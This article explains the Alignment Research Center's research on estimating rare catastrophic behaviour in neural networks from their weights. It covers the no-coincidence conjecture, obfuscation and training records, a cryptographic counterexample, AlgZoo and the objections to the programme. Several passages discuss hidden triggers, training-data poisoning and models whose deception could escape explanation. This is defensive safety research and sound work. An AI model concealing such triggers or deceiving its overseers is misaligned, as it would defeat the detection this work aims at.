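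In a wide random layer, the covariance between two different neurons is usually around 1/√n, where n is the width, so the terms the method ignores shrink as the network widens. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink, so Wu and colleagues treat such terms separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

The table shows how error and compute grow with width at fixed depth, ignoring constant factors. The factorised version stores the cumulants more compactly.

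| Highest order of cumulant | Mean squared error | Operations, basic version | Operations, factorised version | Operations for sampling with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The theorem guarantees a smaller advantage, a factor of n for the factorised version, because it covers every sufficiently small target error, not just those in the table. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, whereas the experiments used ReLUs. Wu and colleagues checked the answers against 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion). At width 256, the factorised versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight hidden layers and fourth-order cumulants, they were worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but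 other steps take most of the running time in the current code.

The estimator's main weakness is depth, because its error grows with each layer while sampling error does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error scales as (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers and cumulants up to order K. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the target error is very small. The matching sampling principle is therefore unproved even for random multilayer perceptrons. ARC has also tried the principle on other random objects, and *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on overlaps of random halfspaces, solution counts of random 3-SAT formulas, and random permanents.

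The method does best at estimating the probabilities of rare events, where sampling is weakest. In one test, the network's last step output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was the probability of exceeding 3. With a computing budget of 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once that probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The estimator's typical error was still under 30% when the probability was about 1 in 570,000, and it was more accurate than every alternative until the probability was nearly 1 in 57 million. ARC wants this ability for triggers, but so far its method has guarantees only for networks with random weights, which are not a safety concern.

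### The no-coincidence conjecture

An estimator designed for random networks will be badly wrong about some networks. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture concerns these exceptions. It formalises the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

Eric Neyman set out the formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It uses reversible circuits, whose gates can all be run backwards, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice, such that:

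- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. If n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that does too. A random circuit should therefore have about a million inputs for which this happens. The probability of having none is about e^(−1,000,000), or less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰,⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the size that Neyman suggests, so no circuit should satisfy P by chance alone. Some circuits do satisfy P, such as the one that flips every bit, which turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit that satisfies P has some structure that advice can describe.

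Aaronson described a neural network version of the question in his 2025 talk and credited it to Christiano. The network takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers, and an all-negative output represents a catastrophe. The verifier has to distinguish a network with random weights from one that never produces an all-negative output. If n = 20 and the outputs behave independently, the arithmetic is the same as for circuits.

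The conjecture combines average-case and worst-case requirements. Random instances set the baseline, as in the distributional problems of average-case complexity, but an explanation must exist for every exception, including any that an adversary designs. Obfuscation does not immediately refute the conjecture, which requires only that good advice exists. If someone obfuscated a circuit, the advice could include the original program and the obfuscator's random choices, which the verifier could check by repeating the obfuscation. An inspector without that information would still have to find the advice, and the conjecture does not imply that anyone can.

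A verifier's acceptance of a circuit does not prove that the circuit has property P either. For example, a circuit could take three blocks of n bits, change nothing if the first block solves a certain logical formula, and otherwise flip every bit in the last block. This circuit has property P exactly when the formula has no solution, so deciding P is coNP-hard. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists reject. The 99% clause avoids this by allowing the verifier to accept every circuit built this way, even when the formula has a solution. This is a serious limitation for safety, since a network with one catastrophic input could pass for the same reason.

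Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He suspects that a network with such an unlikely property might, by default, have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Neither side has strong evidence. ARC relies on the fact that surprising facts in mathematics have usually turned out to have explanations, but that record covers only the facts mathematicians chose to study. Neyman also expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. People might still come to trust a specific verifier after long use, as they do with ciphers.

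### When random networks behave like random functions

The arithmetic behind the conjecture assumes that a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) showed that for very wide networks, this depends on whether the activation function (the nonlinear operation in each neuron) averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU fails this condition because its average is 0.399, but subtracting 0.399 from its output makes the average zero. The S-shaped function tanh already averages to zero.

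Their formula shows how the correlation between a network's responses to two inputs changes from layer to layer. For a pair that starts with a correlation of 0.5, it gives:

| Activation function | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 0.399 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

A deep random network with ordinary ReLUs gives almost the same output for every input of the same size, so it would not be surprising if no input made all of its outputs negative. Using shifted ReLUs instead makes the correlation between outputs for different inputs fall towards zero.

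Dunbar and Aaronson's result relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width, and it shows only that the remaining dependence shrinks as a power of the width. In random reversible circuits, the dependence is exponentially small. A neural network might need to be exponentially wide to match that, which would make it too large to build.

They also state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks, but say they are agnostic about it. As printed, this version gives the network as many outputs as input bits. A random network would then have, on average, one input for which every output is negative. If the outputs for different inputs behave independently, more than a third of random networks would have no such input. That is too common to count as a coincidence, and no verifier could satisfy the 99% clause. The version in Aaronson's talk has twice as many input bits as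 outputs and does not have this problem.

### Recording structure during training

Training selects weights for low loss, so a trained network is extremely atypical of random networks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover trained networks. They used their estimator to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the estimator becomes less reliable once training has changed the weights.

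They propose treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. The estimator would handle the random part as before and use advice about the structured part. Winer describes the idea as turning worst-case instances into average-case ones, because a very unusual set of weights may be a typical draw from some other distribution. His example is AlphaZero, whose weights are all determined by a random seed and a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm. But running that program means repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the previous one but faster to run.

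ARC would collect such advice by watching training. An estimator with this advice would predict how often the model causes a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that predicted rate, without having to find an input on which the model misbehaves.

Watching training could also get around obfuscation. Someone who saw two primes before they were multiplied doesn't need to factor the product, and an inspector who saw a program before it was obfuscated doesn't need to undo the obfuscation. This only helps people who have a genuine training record. Someone who buys a finished model has to trust the supplier, and a dishonest supplier could invent a record. An attacker who poisons the training data may also keep a secret that never passes through the developer's computers. If the model learned to run an obfuscated program from a web page, the record would show only the obfuscated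 version.

Nobody has yet shown that the plan works for even one interesting network. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

### A summary that exists but seems infeasible to compute

Let x be the data and random choices used to train a model, and let f(x) be the trained model, which is much shorter than x. Some questions are easy to answer from x but not from f(x), even though f(x) determines the answers. Neyman asks whether an efficient algorithm can always turn x into a summary, about as long as the model, that makes these questions easy.

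Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two primes, b a fixed number, and f(x) the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. The questions ask for the remainder of cˣ, where c is some power of b modulo N. With N = 33, b = 2 and x = 1,234,567, the "model" f(x) is 29. With c = 17, the answer is 8.

The right summary of x is its remainder after division by φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the two primes. Here φ(33) = 2 × 10 = 20, and 1,234,567 leaves the remainder 7. Raising either base to the power 7 gives the right result, since 2⁷ = 128 leaves 29 after division by 33 and 17⁷ leaves 8. The exponent 7 can therefore replace 1,234,567 for every base.

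However, nobody can compute this summary without knowing φ(N), and anyone who has φ(N) can factor N, because p + q = N − φ(N) + 1. In the example, the primes add up to 14 and multiply to 33, so they are 3 and 11. Even an algorithm that produced only the summary would reveal the factors, because subtracting 7 from 1,234,567 gives a multiple of φ(N), and a standard method factors N from any such multiple. With primes of 1,024 bits, x would have about a million bits and the summary about 2,000. A developer could store x and answer every question from it, but could not compress it to the summary.

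The example does not settle Neyman's question, because some other short summary might work. Aaronson says only that it is unclear how to compute one without factoring N, and a large quantum computer could factor N. The example is also much tidier than real training, which does not involve raising numbers to secret powers. Still, it shows that a general theorem guaranteeing short training summaries would probably have to exclude cryptographic functions. ARC might then have to rely on some special property of gradient descent, or keep far more of the training record than it would like.

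### Very small networks that nobody has explained

The best way to test whether trained networks can be analyzed is to try analyzing very small ones. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of random numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. For ARC, explaining such a network means deriving its accuracy from its weights.

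| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

ARC divided the smallest network's possible inputs into six regions, and the network is linear within each one. In four regions, the signs and relative sizes of the slopes guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the slopes for the two numbers are equal only to within about 1 part in 2,000, so the network errs when the numbers are almost equal. This analysis gives the error rate in a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

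Checking regions one by one becomes impractical for long lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable roles and found five. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and others compare the latest number with a running maximum. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the partial explanation does not give a good estimate of the original network's accuracy, because most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections with no obvious role, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up.

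Several outsiders have tried since. Some found simple formulas that describe groups of neurons well, but fitted them to observed behaviour instead of deriving them from the weights. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, one person claimed to have computed the network's accuracy exactly, but the code is private and nobody has confirmed the claim. The reported figure matches a sampled estimate to six decimal places. A sampled estimate normally has some random error, so the match suggests that both numbers came from the same samples.

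These failures look more like the result of missing tools than of computational hardness. No hardness theorem applies to a single network with 432 weights. The network's accuracy is also easy to estimate, since about 45,000 random inputs measure it to within roughly a tenth of a percentage point. ARC's progress on the five neurons makes a hidden cipher unlikely too. Verification tools once failed on collision-avoidance networks that they now handle in minutes, and tools for this network could improve in the same way. Still, researchers who lack the tools for a network with 432 weights are a long way from analysing one with billions.

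Results for larger networks are mixed. Hilton and his colleagues tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the networks' internals beat plain sampling, but black-box methods that steered the search towards inputs likely to produce the rare output did even better.

### Whether explaining is harder than finding

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second and riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising facts by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviour, and Christiano hopes it could also find the explanations. He puts the chance of the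 second bet being right at less than 50-50, and gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant.

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* directs readers to the objections of David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can create a formal language for all the informal arguments that convince mathematicians. But he worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if they may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, they will overlook deception.

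Matolcsi also thinks that an automated search for explanations could waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its resources rediscovering gravity and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception. Limiting the search to what the model "understands" would require a definition of understanding that nobody has.

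Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system without accepting any brute facts. For example, ARC should be able to predict from the rules of chess and a network's weights how much losing a queen lowers its chance of winning. It would accept brute facts only about data from the outside world, and would prefer simple ones like "Obama follows Barack" to ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to limit the search for explanations. One explanation about as long as the network should answer typical questions about it, although a very specific question might need extra advice as long as the question.

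This reply answers the worry about brute facts better than the worry about difficulty. Christiano concedes that the new version is more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. The new version does make the plan easier to test, because the AlgZoo networks process random numbers and ARC cannot blame a failure there on facts about the outside world. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

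So far, explaining trained networks has been much harder than training them. Training a network with 432 weights takes little computation, but several researchers have failed to explain the result. This comparison is not quite fair to Christiano's bet, which concerns an automated search for explanations that nobody has built. People working by hand would be slow at training networks too. He expects that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
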